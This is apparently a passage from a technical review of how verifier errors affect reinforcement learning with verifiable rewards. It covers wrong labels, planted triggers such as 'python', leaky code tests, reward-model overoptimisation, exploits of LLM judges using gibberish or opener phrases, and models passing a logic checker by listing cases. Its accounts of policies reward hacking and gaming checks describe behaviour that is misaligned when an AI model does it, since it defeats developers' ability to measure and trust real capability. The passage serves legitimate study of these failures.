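These labels do more harm than coin tosses because they reward wrong answers that the policy already tends to give. Suppose the true answer to a problem is 12, but the answer key lists 15, which is also the policy's usual mistake. If three of eight responses end in 12, four in 15 and one in something else, the checker accepts only the four 15s. On this problem the FNR is 1 and the FPR is 0.8, so J is −0.8, and every update makes the mistake more common.

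The training records fit this explanation. The average reward was 149 per cent higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the model could reproduce its own old answers more easily than it could produce correct ones. When both models had several attempts at each problem, the trained model's solve rate was also up to 6.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. Slower learning alone should not make a model unable to solve problems it could solve before.

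Random labels were worse. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with arbitrary whole numbers, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. A checker using these labels rejects almost everything, so J is close to 0 and the theory predicts drift. One possible explanation for the drop is that, with sixteen responses per group, a single accepted response gets an advantage of +3.87, so the largest updates reinforce answers that matched an arbitrary number by chance.

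Human errors in training data can also reduce a model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating plain English into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Each of five models was 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original questions than when trained on the corrected ones. They tested all the models on a separately corrected benchmark, so faulty test questions are unlikely to explain the gap.

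### Good enough and destructive

The two papers report fairly similar losses, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Plesner and colleagues estimate a loss of about 2 points when the checker reverses 30 per cent of groups, while Zhu and Kang find a loss of about 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong labels. On MATH-500, Lv and colleagues found a loss of 3.8 points at 40 per cent, and Zhu and Kang found a loss of more than 3 points at 50 per cent. Whether a loss of 2 or 3 points is tolerable depends on what clean data would cost. These comparisons are rough because the tasks and models differ.

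The larger disagreement is about errors that repeat on every pass. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the checker misjudges a problem on some passes but judges it correctly on most, so J is positive for every problem and the policy eventually learns to favour correct answers. In Zhu and Kang's, a mislabelled problem has the same wrong answer on every pass, so more training strengthens the mistake. Zhu and Kang object to experiments like Lv and colleagues' because most real checkers are deterministic and so repeat their errors. An imperfect checker can therefore be good enough when its errors average out, but wrong labels do lasting damage when they match answers the policy already tends to give.

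Much of the evidence that training tolerates random reward errors comes from Qwen models, which can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the maths scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to Zhu and Kang, it also reported gains of up to 24 points on MATH-500 from labels that were supposed to be entirely wrong, and suggested that training brings out reasoning patterns the model had already learned. But some of those labels were correct, and rewarding format alone worked at least as well as using a cleaned set of wrong labels. So a Qwen model's improvement under noisy rewards does not prove that it learned from the remaining signal. A more useful test compares the noisy run with one that uses exact rewards and one that rewards only format, and preferably repeats the comparison with a model from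 a different family.

### Real false negatives do not average out

Real checkers follow fixed rules, so their false negatives, like Zhu and Kang's labels, recur each time the same answer appears. These errors are less harmful than those labels in one respect, because rejecting a correct answer does not by itself reward a wrong one.

Checker errors also cluster within groups of responses. GRPO is usually said to resist noise because averaging over a group dilutes any one mistake, but Xin points out that this requires the mistakes to be independent. The correlation of 0.53 described earlier suggests that they often are not. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.66, which makes a group of eight responses worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The 0.66 estimate comes from an unfinished sample of about 6,500 groups. If it holds up, errors may cluster more as policies improve.

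Part of the correlation would exist even if the checker made mistakes at random, because only correct responses can be false negatives, and correct responses are more common on easy problems. The differences between answer formats described earlier suggest that notation also matters, although difficulty may explain some of those differences too.

Clustering alone would not ruin training. Plesner and colleagues analyze a checker that makes one decision for a whole group. With no false positives and a false negative rate of 0.3, seven groups in ten keep exactly the right advantages and the other three get none. If the checker decided afresh on every pass, the policy would learn from fewer groups at a time and need more passes.

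A checker that can't match 84/13 to 6.46 makes the same error every time it compares them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that it rejects every correct response to 15 per cent of the problems and none to the rest. Rad and colleagues' equation applies to each problem separately, so J is 0 for that 15 per cent and 1 for the others. More training on the same verdicts would not help with the problems where J is 0, even though the average J of 0.85 suggests only slightly slower learning. The policy could still improve on those problems by learning from similar ones, or by chance produce a form the checker accepts, but neither possibility arises in an experiment that decides at random, for each response, whether the checker makes an error.

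## Consistent and random errors: wrong rejections against wrong acceptances

J gives the two kinds of error equal weight. A checker has a J of 0.7 if it rejects 30 per cent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, or if it accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones. Comparing training runs that use these two checkers can show whether they harm the model equally.

### Random errors at the same J

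In the runs by Rad and colleagues at a J of 0.3, the model ended at 16.0 per cent when the checker made only false negatives, 14.6 per cent when it made only false positives, and 20.8 per cent with exact rewards. The difference between the results with the two faulty checkers is about eight of the 594 problems.

Rad and colleagues take this as support for their result that random false negatives slow the end of training. But by that result, the checker with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse.

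Their equation for the speed of learning, which divides J by the standard deviation of the rewards, fits the measurement better. At the model's starting accuracy of 12.8 per cent, the checker with false positives accepts about 74 per cent of responses, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44. The checker with false negatives accepts about 4 per cent, which gives 0.19, so learning with it should be 2.3 times as fast. Above 50 per cent accuracy, the order reverses. This calculation treats all problems as equally hard, so it is only a rough guide.

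Egashira and colleagues found that whether wrong rejections or wrong acceptances did more harm depended on the model. They added random errors to the checker for their decimal sums, one kind at a time. The table shows the share of test responses that were correct after training.

| Checker used in training | J | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 1.0 | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 0.8 | 84.0% | 89.7% |
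| Rejects 20% of correct answers | 0.8 | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers | 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers | 0.5 | 84.1% | 80.0% |

False positives lowered Qwen's score by a point or two more than false negatives did. For OLMo, the two lowered the score about equally at 20 per cent, but at 50 per cent false negatives lowered it by 7.4 points more than false positives did.

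This may be because the damage depends on how often the policy is right. If the policy solves a hard problem in 10 of 100 attempts, a checker that accepts half of the wrong answers will reward the 10 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so only 18 per cent of the rewarded responses are correct. A checker that instead rejects half of the correct answers will reward only 5 responses, but all of them are correct.

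On an easy problem that the policy solves in 90 of 100 attempts, the second checker rejects 45 correct responses and 10 wrong ones, so about 82 per cent of the responses it penalises are correct. The first checker rejects only wrong responses. False positives should therefore do more harm early in training, and false negatives more harm late. OLMo reached a higher accuracy than Qwen with exact rewards, and may have spent more of its training on sums it could mostly solve. Nobody has tested this explanation, and both models began at around 20 per cent accuracy.

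Plesner and colleagues ran a wider comparison on basic Python problems, with five settings for each error rate. Their grid contains ten pairs of runs in which the FNR and FPR are swapped, which leaves J unchanged. The run with more false negatives had the higher peak reward in six pairs, the lower in three, and the same in one. On average, its peak was about half a point higher. With 50 per cent false negatives and 5 per cent false positives, the peak reward was 89.6, against 87.8 for the reverse. With 50 per cent false negatives and 15 per cent false positives, however, it was 86.0, against 88.6 for the reverse.

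Plesner and colleagues used one random seed throughout and conclude that these differences don't establish a general preference. The grid is also an insensitive test. When both error rates were 50 per cent, the verdicts contained no information about correctness, but the reward still peaked at 78.1, probably because a separate penalty for bad formatting continued to work.

Rad and colleagues nevertheless warn developers that false positives are especially dangerous, and Gupta and Joshi cite their comparison as evidence that false positives do more harm at equal J. OLMo's result is a clear exception. For random errors, the evidence doesn't show that either kind is generally worse.

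### A floor under one error and a ceiling over the other

The comparison changes when the errors follow a pattern. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes 80-step GRPO runs with a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training with exact rewards raised accuracy to 44.4 per cent, from 18.3 per cent for the untrained model with three worked examples in its prompt. When the checker reversed 10 per cent of its verdicts at random, training produced 91 per cent of that gain with one seed and 106 per cent with the other. When the reward depended only on format, training produced 30 and 16 per cent of the gain. A format-only reward is an extreme case of systematic false positives, since it accepts every wrong answer in the required format.

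A policy can avoid a systematic false negative by changing the form of its answer, but the answer still has to be correct. A systematic false positive lets it pass the checker with a wrong answer.

If a checker makes only false negatives and accepts 85 per cent of a policy's responses, at least 85 per cent of the responses are correct. If it makes only false positives, at most 85 per cent are correct, and possibly none. With only false negatives, training may still fail to improve the policy, because the acceptance rate may never rise, but the policy can earn a high reward only by answering correctly.

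A false positive can spread fast under the cruder training method described earlier, in which the policy copies its own accepted responses. Suppose the policy gets 20 per cent of its sums right, and 1 per cent of its responses contain a word that makes the checker accept anything. Responses with the word are five times as likely to be accepted as the others, so their odds grow fivefold each round. If accuracy on the other responses stays the same, the share of responses with the word rises from 1 to 56 per cent in three rounds. A checker with only false negatives never accepts a style of response that never gives a right answer, so that style can't spread.

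### Near misses, "Certainly" and "python"

Egashira and colleagues tested several such false positives, again on decimal sums. Correct answers always earned a reward, and so did some wrong ones.

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Less than 10% away from the true total | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Less than 100% away from the true total | 66.9% | 50.8% |
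| Any in a response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any in a response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The smallest loss here is 16.4 points. In the runs where the checker rejected one bracket format or its absence, the largest was 8.9.

The tolerance for near misses resembles a choice that a developer may make to allow for rounding. If the true total is 1043.9201, a 10 per cent tolerance accepts anything from about 940 to 1148, which a policy can reach with careless arithmetic. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Most groups then had uniform rewards, so training stalled. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau, meaning that accuracy rises and then settles below the level that exact rewards would give. Accuracy didn't fall, because the policy has to get close to the right total in order to get it right.

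The two words had very different effects, although the checker treated them the same way. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of the response and then mostly did the sum properly. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. In one example, the true total was 79.637 and the invented output led to an answer of −33.054. Rewarding "python" had changed the whole response, so that the model no longer did the arithmetic, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

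### Predicting which trigger does the damage

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, they take all the responses that contain it, S_t, and average the advantages that an error-free checker would have given them:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

In a group of four with one correct response, that response has a true advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If the trigger appears only in wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest.

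To test the idea, they sampled 10,240 responses from untrained OLMo and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of them. They then trained about 60 models, each with a checker that accepted any response containing one of these phrases. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase that earns a reward | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
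| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. One such phrase, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. A phrase with a positive advantage led to a plateau whether or not it was common, because training on correct answers made it more frequent anyway. A rare phrase with a negative advantage did no harm, because correct answers seldom contained it and the policy dropped it before the false reward could reinforce it.

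The four examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. "Let me verify" has a small negative product and did almost no damage, while the two phrases with positive products did more, so the two factors have to be considered separately. The study also provides little evidence about triggers outside its narrow range, where even a "rare" trigger appears in about one response in twenty. In addition, 18 of the runs stopped early, mostly because collapsing policies wrote very long responses.

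Both factors depend on the model, so a checker that makes one model collapse can leave another unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the rule that made the base models collapse had no effect on it. But it did worse than the base models when the checker accepted near misses. Every tolerance Egashira and colleagues tried except the smallest, one part in 10,000, led to collapse. They suggest that this model could already get close to the right total, so rewarding close answers gave it nothing to improve.

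### Smaller errors that do more harm

A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues cut the band of accepted near misses in half, keeping only the part above the true total or only the part below it. This lowered the initial FPR, but both models ended up worse than with the full band, especially OLMo.

They conclude that a one-sided band pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. With a band on both sides, the true total is in the middle, so it is the safest answer for a policy that makes small mistakes. If the checker accepts only answers between the true total and 10 per cent above it, the middle is 5 per cent too high, and a policy whose answers centre on the exact total gets no reward whenever its answer is slightly low.

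How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" earned a reward only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50 per cent the policy didn't exploit the word, and training was close to normal. The growth equation suggests that this is because a trigger that always works earns at least as much reward as doing the arithmetic, however accurate the policy becomes, while one that works half the time earns more only if the policy gets fewer than half its sums right. Both models could soon do better than that.

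Some false positives are hard to trigger even when they are fully consistent. In another set of runs, the checker accepted any response whose length was within a certain interval. The false positive rate mostly stayed below 30 per cent and training was only delayed, apparently because the policy couldn't control the length of its responses precisely. The policy did worse when the interval was around 300, close to the usual length of its responses.

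When the checker also rejected the bracket format, the false positives still produced the same plateaus and collapses. Only the much harsher rule against English, described earlier, changed the outcome. The main false positives had the same effects across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, which trained for 250 steps instead of 500.

### Occasional access to the truth

A developer might have an accurate checker that is too expensive to run at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested how much of the damage could be prevented by alternating an error-free checker with a faulty one. With near misses or "Certainly", using the error-free checker at one step in ten was mostly enough to make training slower instead of leaving it at a plateau. With "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the error-free checker at every second step.

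The policies usually kept the trigger. They wrote "Certainly" and also got the sum right, so both checkers accepted their responses. Once the faulty checker accepted every response, the steps that used it had no effect on the policy, and nearly all further learning came from the steps that used the accurate checker. The faulty checker's FPR still rose to almost 100 per cent in most of these runs, so anyone looking only at that figure would have concluded that the remedy had failed.

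### Leaky tests that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues planted all of these triggers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied false positives that occur naturally by training models on MBPP with two sets of tests. The original tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. The other set, from the extension MBPP+, has about 105 per task. Zhang registered the design and the main criteria before collecting the results.

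The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five seeds and 400 steps of GRPO on 250 tasks. The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. They scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out tasks, where both sets of policies were graded with the extra tests. The upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set for a meaningful loss.

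Even so, a loss at the limit of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain from training, because both sets of policies improved by only about 2 points overall. On the other hand, the gap was small even though scoring with the extra tests should favour the policies trained on them.

Many of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones weren't wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 that had earned a reward and confirmed real bugs in 47.6 per cent. The others had failed for reasons such as a timeout, an invalid input or an extra test that rejected correct code. The stricter tests therefore also had false negatives, so the experiment compared two imperfect checkers.

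Still, wrong programs did earn rewards that might have shaped the policy. In 12 per cent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantages went to wrong programs. Yet wrong programs didn't grow as a share of the rewarded programs. Two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, showed no growth either, even in new runs of 800 steps, though a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The untrained models were already producing the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing mistakes and that the policy didn't learn to exploit the tests.

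"Certainly" works on any sum, so every reward for it strengthens the same habit. But a leaky test accepts a particular wrong program for one task, and learning to write that program doesn't help the policy on the next task. In the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so there was probably no common trick to learn.

The wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment were also specific to each problem, and they did lasting harm. But those keys rejected the right answer as well as accepting a wrong one, whereas Zhang's original tests generally accepted correct programs too, so a policy could improve at the tasks without losing any reward.

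Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, also trained on natural false positives without a collapse. They used the public tests of three programming benchmarks, which never reject a correct program. Before training, 21 to 65 per cent of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed these tests were wrong. Plain GRPO still raised the share of problems the model solved in sixteen attempts, from 13.6 to 15.9 per cent on the benchmark with the most false positives and by about 2 points on the others. These gains are less surprising given that the tests rejected roughly nine in ten wrong programs, which put J at about 0.9. Where most accepted programs were still faulty, it was because most of the programs the model wrote were wrong.

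The same model scored higher, 19.5 per cent on the first benchmark, when trained with a method that learns only from rejected programs and does not directly reward accepted ones. This suggests that the false positives hurt performance. But learning only from rejections may also keep the model's attempts more varied, which helps when it has sixteen of them, and the two effects cannot be separated without a run on complete tests.

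Natural false positives can be much worse when the same trick works on every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule, but its checker tests only whether the answer labels the examples correctly. Trained models could pass by listing the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. In one training run, the true reward stalled at about step 250 while the checker's reward kept rising. The checker was exploitable even though it was a deterministic program with handwritten rules.

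### False negatives with no way round them

Wrong rejections are the milder error only if the policy can switch to another correct form that the checker accepts. If a checker rejects every answer in a domain, every reward there is zero. Gupta and Joshi report a plateau in this case, which Egashira and colleagues deduced rather than measured, though the deduction is safe. For those problems, a test that accepts correct programs along with some wrong ones would be better, because a policy can learn something from a reward that is sometimes wrong.

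The case against false positives is therefore strongest when a policy can trigger the same consistent error on many problems but can avoid wrong rejections by rewriting a correct answer. The floor argument gives a reason to expect false positives to be worse in this case, and experiments on two model families agree. Those experiments all used decimal sums and planted triggers, so they show what such an error can do, but not how often ordinary checkers contain one.

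## One-sided checkers compared with learned reward models

A checker that accepts no wrong answers puts a floor under accuracy, and the floor holds however hard the policy is optimised. To see why, let a be the average reward, c the share of responses that are correct, m the share that are correct but rejected, and w the share that are wrong but accepted. Then

a = c − m + w

because the accepted responses are the correct ones, minus those the checker missed, plus the wrong ones it let through. In the invented example of 100 responses, this is 0.52 = 0.60 − 0.09 + 0.01. Since m can't be negative, it follows that c ≥ a − w. If w is zero, accuracy is at least as high as the average reward.

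The inequality holds however the responses were produced, whether by ordinary training, an automated search for adversarial answers, or a person trying to cheat. But it applies only to the problems the checker scored, so a policy that has memorised the training answers can earn a high reward and still fail on new problems.

### How false positives lower the floor

False positives lower the floor on accuracy by w, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. If a checker has a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent on an untrained policy, w is at most 0.025 for that policy. Training can raise w because it changes what the policy writes. If the policy learns to trigger the checker's error every time, w can approach 1, and even a perfect average reward then doesn't guarantee that any answers are correct.

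The rewards alone don't show how large w is. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. They prove that the complete training record, including every response, reward and gradient, has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can reliably detect the errors. Detecting them requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of some accepted responses.

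If the checker instead makes only false negatives, the developer can't determine m from the record either. But not knowing m only leads the developer to underestimate the policy, whereas not knowing w may lead them to overestimate it.

Moya and colleagues also work out when reward and accuracy move in opposite directions. Suppose the acceptance rate, and so the reward, rises from 50 to 60 per cent, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Correct responses then fall from 45 to 42 per cent of the total.

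In their equations, two effects determine whether the share of accepted responses that are wrong grows. The first always increases it, because wrong responses contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so a larger share makes training reinforce whatever distinguishes them from correct ones more strongly. The second can raise or lower it, depending on whether the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favour the accepted errors. For example, if careful working makes both a right answer and a fake one more convincing, the second effect adds to the first. The result describes only the policy's next small step, so it doesn't imply that hacking, once begun, must continue.

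### Why selection favours overestimates

A learned reward model has no such floor because it can score responses too high as well as too low. Suppose a policy writes 16 responses of exactly equal quality, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The response with the highest score is the one with the most positive error, and with 16 responses that error averages 1.77 standard deviations. With 1,000 responses it averages 3.24.

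Selecting on such a score can still be worthwhile. If the responses also differ in quality, with the same standard deviation as the errors, the highest of 16 scores averages 2.5 of those standard deviations above the mean. On average, half of that is quality and half is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the share due to quality, for independent normal errors, as Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). With this kind of error, expected quality always rises with the score, but by less than the score does.

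A checker with only false negatives can't overrate the selected response, because its errors only make scores too low. False positives make overrating possible again, even if they are rare and random. If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, a checker with a false positive rate of 2 per cent will accept at least one of them 28 per cent of the time, and a developer who keeps an accepted response will then keep a wrong one.

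### Overoptimisation curves

Independent errors explain why a learned score exaggerates progress, but not why quality sometimes falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues measured that fall, which they call overoptimisation. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

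The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, two formulas fit the curves:

best of n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Best of n means sampling n responses and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. On the first curve, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. On the second, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

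They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall. A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off, because it limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping early would have. These findings come from one set of tasks, and the gold reward was itself a learned model, so the curves don't measure any gap between that model and what people want.

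Later work has mostly extended the result rather than revised it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but by less each time. Gao and colleagues' formula implies something similar, since splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds only βd log k to the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier studies for taking the proxy as given, without asking how far from the starting policy the proxy's training data can support optimisation.

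### Errors with extreme values

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can make a faulty score safe, and find that it depends on how common extreme scores are. If the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point.

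Suppose a response from the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t². Scores above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time gains at least about 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 from the starting policy. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, it still gains at least 10 points, but the divergence is below 0.0002. Almost all its responses are the same as before, so it has hardly become more useful.

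A reward of 1 or 0 rules this out, because a response that occurs once in 100,000 can add at most 0.00001 to the average reward. The cap on the reward provides this protection, so the checker doesn't have to be sound, and a learned score with a maximum would be protected too. The cap doesn't protect against a trigger that the policy can use on every problem, such as the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

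Current reward models may not have the problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scores unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring one in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

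They prove that weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, provided quality has no upper limit. But they doubt that real errors are independent. Gao and colleagues' curves support that doubt, because the gold reward would not have fallen if the errors had been independent and normally distributed.

### The same policy with different verifiers

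In the closest direct comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same DeepScaleR problems with different verifiers. One run used only the Hugging Face rule-based checker. The others used a hybrid, in which a language model re-examined the responses the rules had rejected. Nearly all the false positives in a hybrid therefore come from the language model.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses rejected by the rules that each language model accepted in a test before training, averaged over four datasets. It also shows how often the most effective of six kinds of attack made the language model accept a wrong answer, and the policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks.

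| Language model added to the rules | Correct responses recovered | Most effective attack | Best average score | Reward left the oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 26% | 57.3 | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 62% | 35% | 55.6 | Yes, near step 450 |
| General-Verifier | 86% | 29% | 57.0 | No |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 78% | 1% | Not reported | No |

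The untrained base model scored 41.0, so the rule-based checker accounted for most of the improvement despite its false negatives. Adding an ordinary language model raised the score by another 2.3 points. Fine-tuning that language model made it more accurate in the test before training, but the policy learned to exploit it with the single braces and gibberish described earlier. The score of 55.6 is from the best checkpoint, before accuracy collapsed.

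The pattern recurred on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the policy scored 58.7 with the rules alone, 60.6 with General-Verifier added and 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier. On the general science questions, the rule-based checker was more useful than the more flexible fine-tuned verifier, even though it rejected more than half of the correct answers. It raised the policy's score on GPQA Diamond from 36.4 to 41.4, while training with the fine-tuned verifier lowered the score to 35.9. In the fine-tuned verifier's run, the training reward came to exceed the oracle reward by about 0.2. By the identity at the start of this section, the verifier must have been accepting wrong answers in at least a fifth of all responses.

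xVerify gives only a verdict and writes no reasoning first. Huang and colleagues report that the gap between its reward and the oracle reward never exceeded 0.004. The policy reached 21.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 per cent for the rules alone and 20.4 per cent for the best hybrid in the table. They suggest two reasons for its resistance. A verifier that writes out its reasoning can be led astray while it does so, and training on verdicts alone may teach a model to ignore irrelevant text. Both are plausible, but they tested only two discriminative verifiers, both from the xVerify family, so the family's training data could also be responsible.

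None of these runs used a reward model that scores responses without an answer key, the kind DeepSeek avoided. The nearest evidence in mathematics concerns process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which such a model provided the only reward, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score on GSM8K fell from 71 to 31 per cent. In another study, 43 per cent of the reward a policy had gained from a process reward model disappeared when its responses were rephrased, which means that much of the gain came from wording.

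### Attacks in tests and attacks in training

Huang and colleagues measured the attack rates by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of wrong answer, such as stray symbols, gibberish and sentences asserting that the answer is correct. The rates don't explain which verifier the policy exploited, because General-Verifier and the original DeepSeek model both accepted some kinds of wrong answer more than a quarter of the time, and the policy exploited neither.

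Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit the DeepSeek model. However, the same base model found an exploit against the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning had cut the success rate of gibberish from 20.8 to 10.6 per cent, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits the policy later used.

An average success rate across many strings may be the wrong measure, because it can obscure a single string that the verifier accepts nearly every time. That kind of string matters most for training. A symbol accepted on only a quarter of problems earns less reward than trying to solve them once the policy can solve more than a quarter. The two verifiers also received different prompts, and only the fine-tuned one saw the original question.

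Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many language-model judges accept responses that contain no answer, only a phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. They noticed this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was accepting them. On one set of test questions, that judge accepted such responses about half the time. Other judges' acceptance rates ranged from almost zero to about two thirds, and larger judges were often more vulnerable.

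In Huang and colleagues' tests, the same 72-billion-parameter model accepted stray symbols only 0.4 per cent of the time. For general-purpose models, they usually left the question out of the prompt and instructed the judge to reject nonsense. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question greatly reduced these false positives, so the prompt probably explains much of the difference. A language-model judge's false positive rate would then depend partly on its prompt.

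The collapsed run also shows a limit of Moya and colleagues' theorem. The rewards did not reveal the problem, but a person who knows that a maths solution seldom fits in 30 tokens would have noticed it from the length of the responses. The theorem excludes such knowledge because it assumes that only the checker's verdict bears on whether a response is correct.

### Sound for the wrong property

Rule-based checkers can also be hacked if they check something other than what the developer wants. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied the logic benchmark mentioned earlier, in which each puzzle describes several trains, some eastbound and some westbound. The intended answer is a rule, such as that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. But the checker tests only whether the answer labels every train correctly, so a model can also pass by listing each train's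 direction.

A second check catches answers that list names instead of giving a rule. It renames the trains and cars and runs the same answer again, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails. The table shows how many answers, out of 1,000 puzzles, passed the original check but failed after renaming. It also shows how many of the 250 hardest puzzles each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

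| Model | Answers that only listed cases | Hardest puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

Most of the listing occurred on hard puzzles, where a real rule is difficult to find. Some answers contained a list disguised as a rule, for example that a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars.

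Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to RLVR, since none of the models trained without it listed cases. This comparison is only suggestive, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because OLMo-3 32B also had RLVR training but never listed cases, although OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, did. Their controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the check after renaming. The gap between the two measures reached about 3.5 points on a scale of 10 by step 500 in the first run, described earlier, but stayed near zero in the second.

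If the task is to label the given trains correctly, the original check has no false positives, so the floor holds. But the developer wanted the model to find rules, and the check doesn't guarantee that it did. Similarly, a sound maths checker provides a floor for final answers but not for the reasoning.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more extreme mismatch in legal reasoning, where the policy was rewarded for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The policy pursued the rewarded features until it filled its entire token budget.

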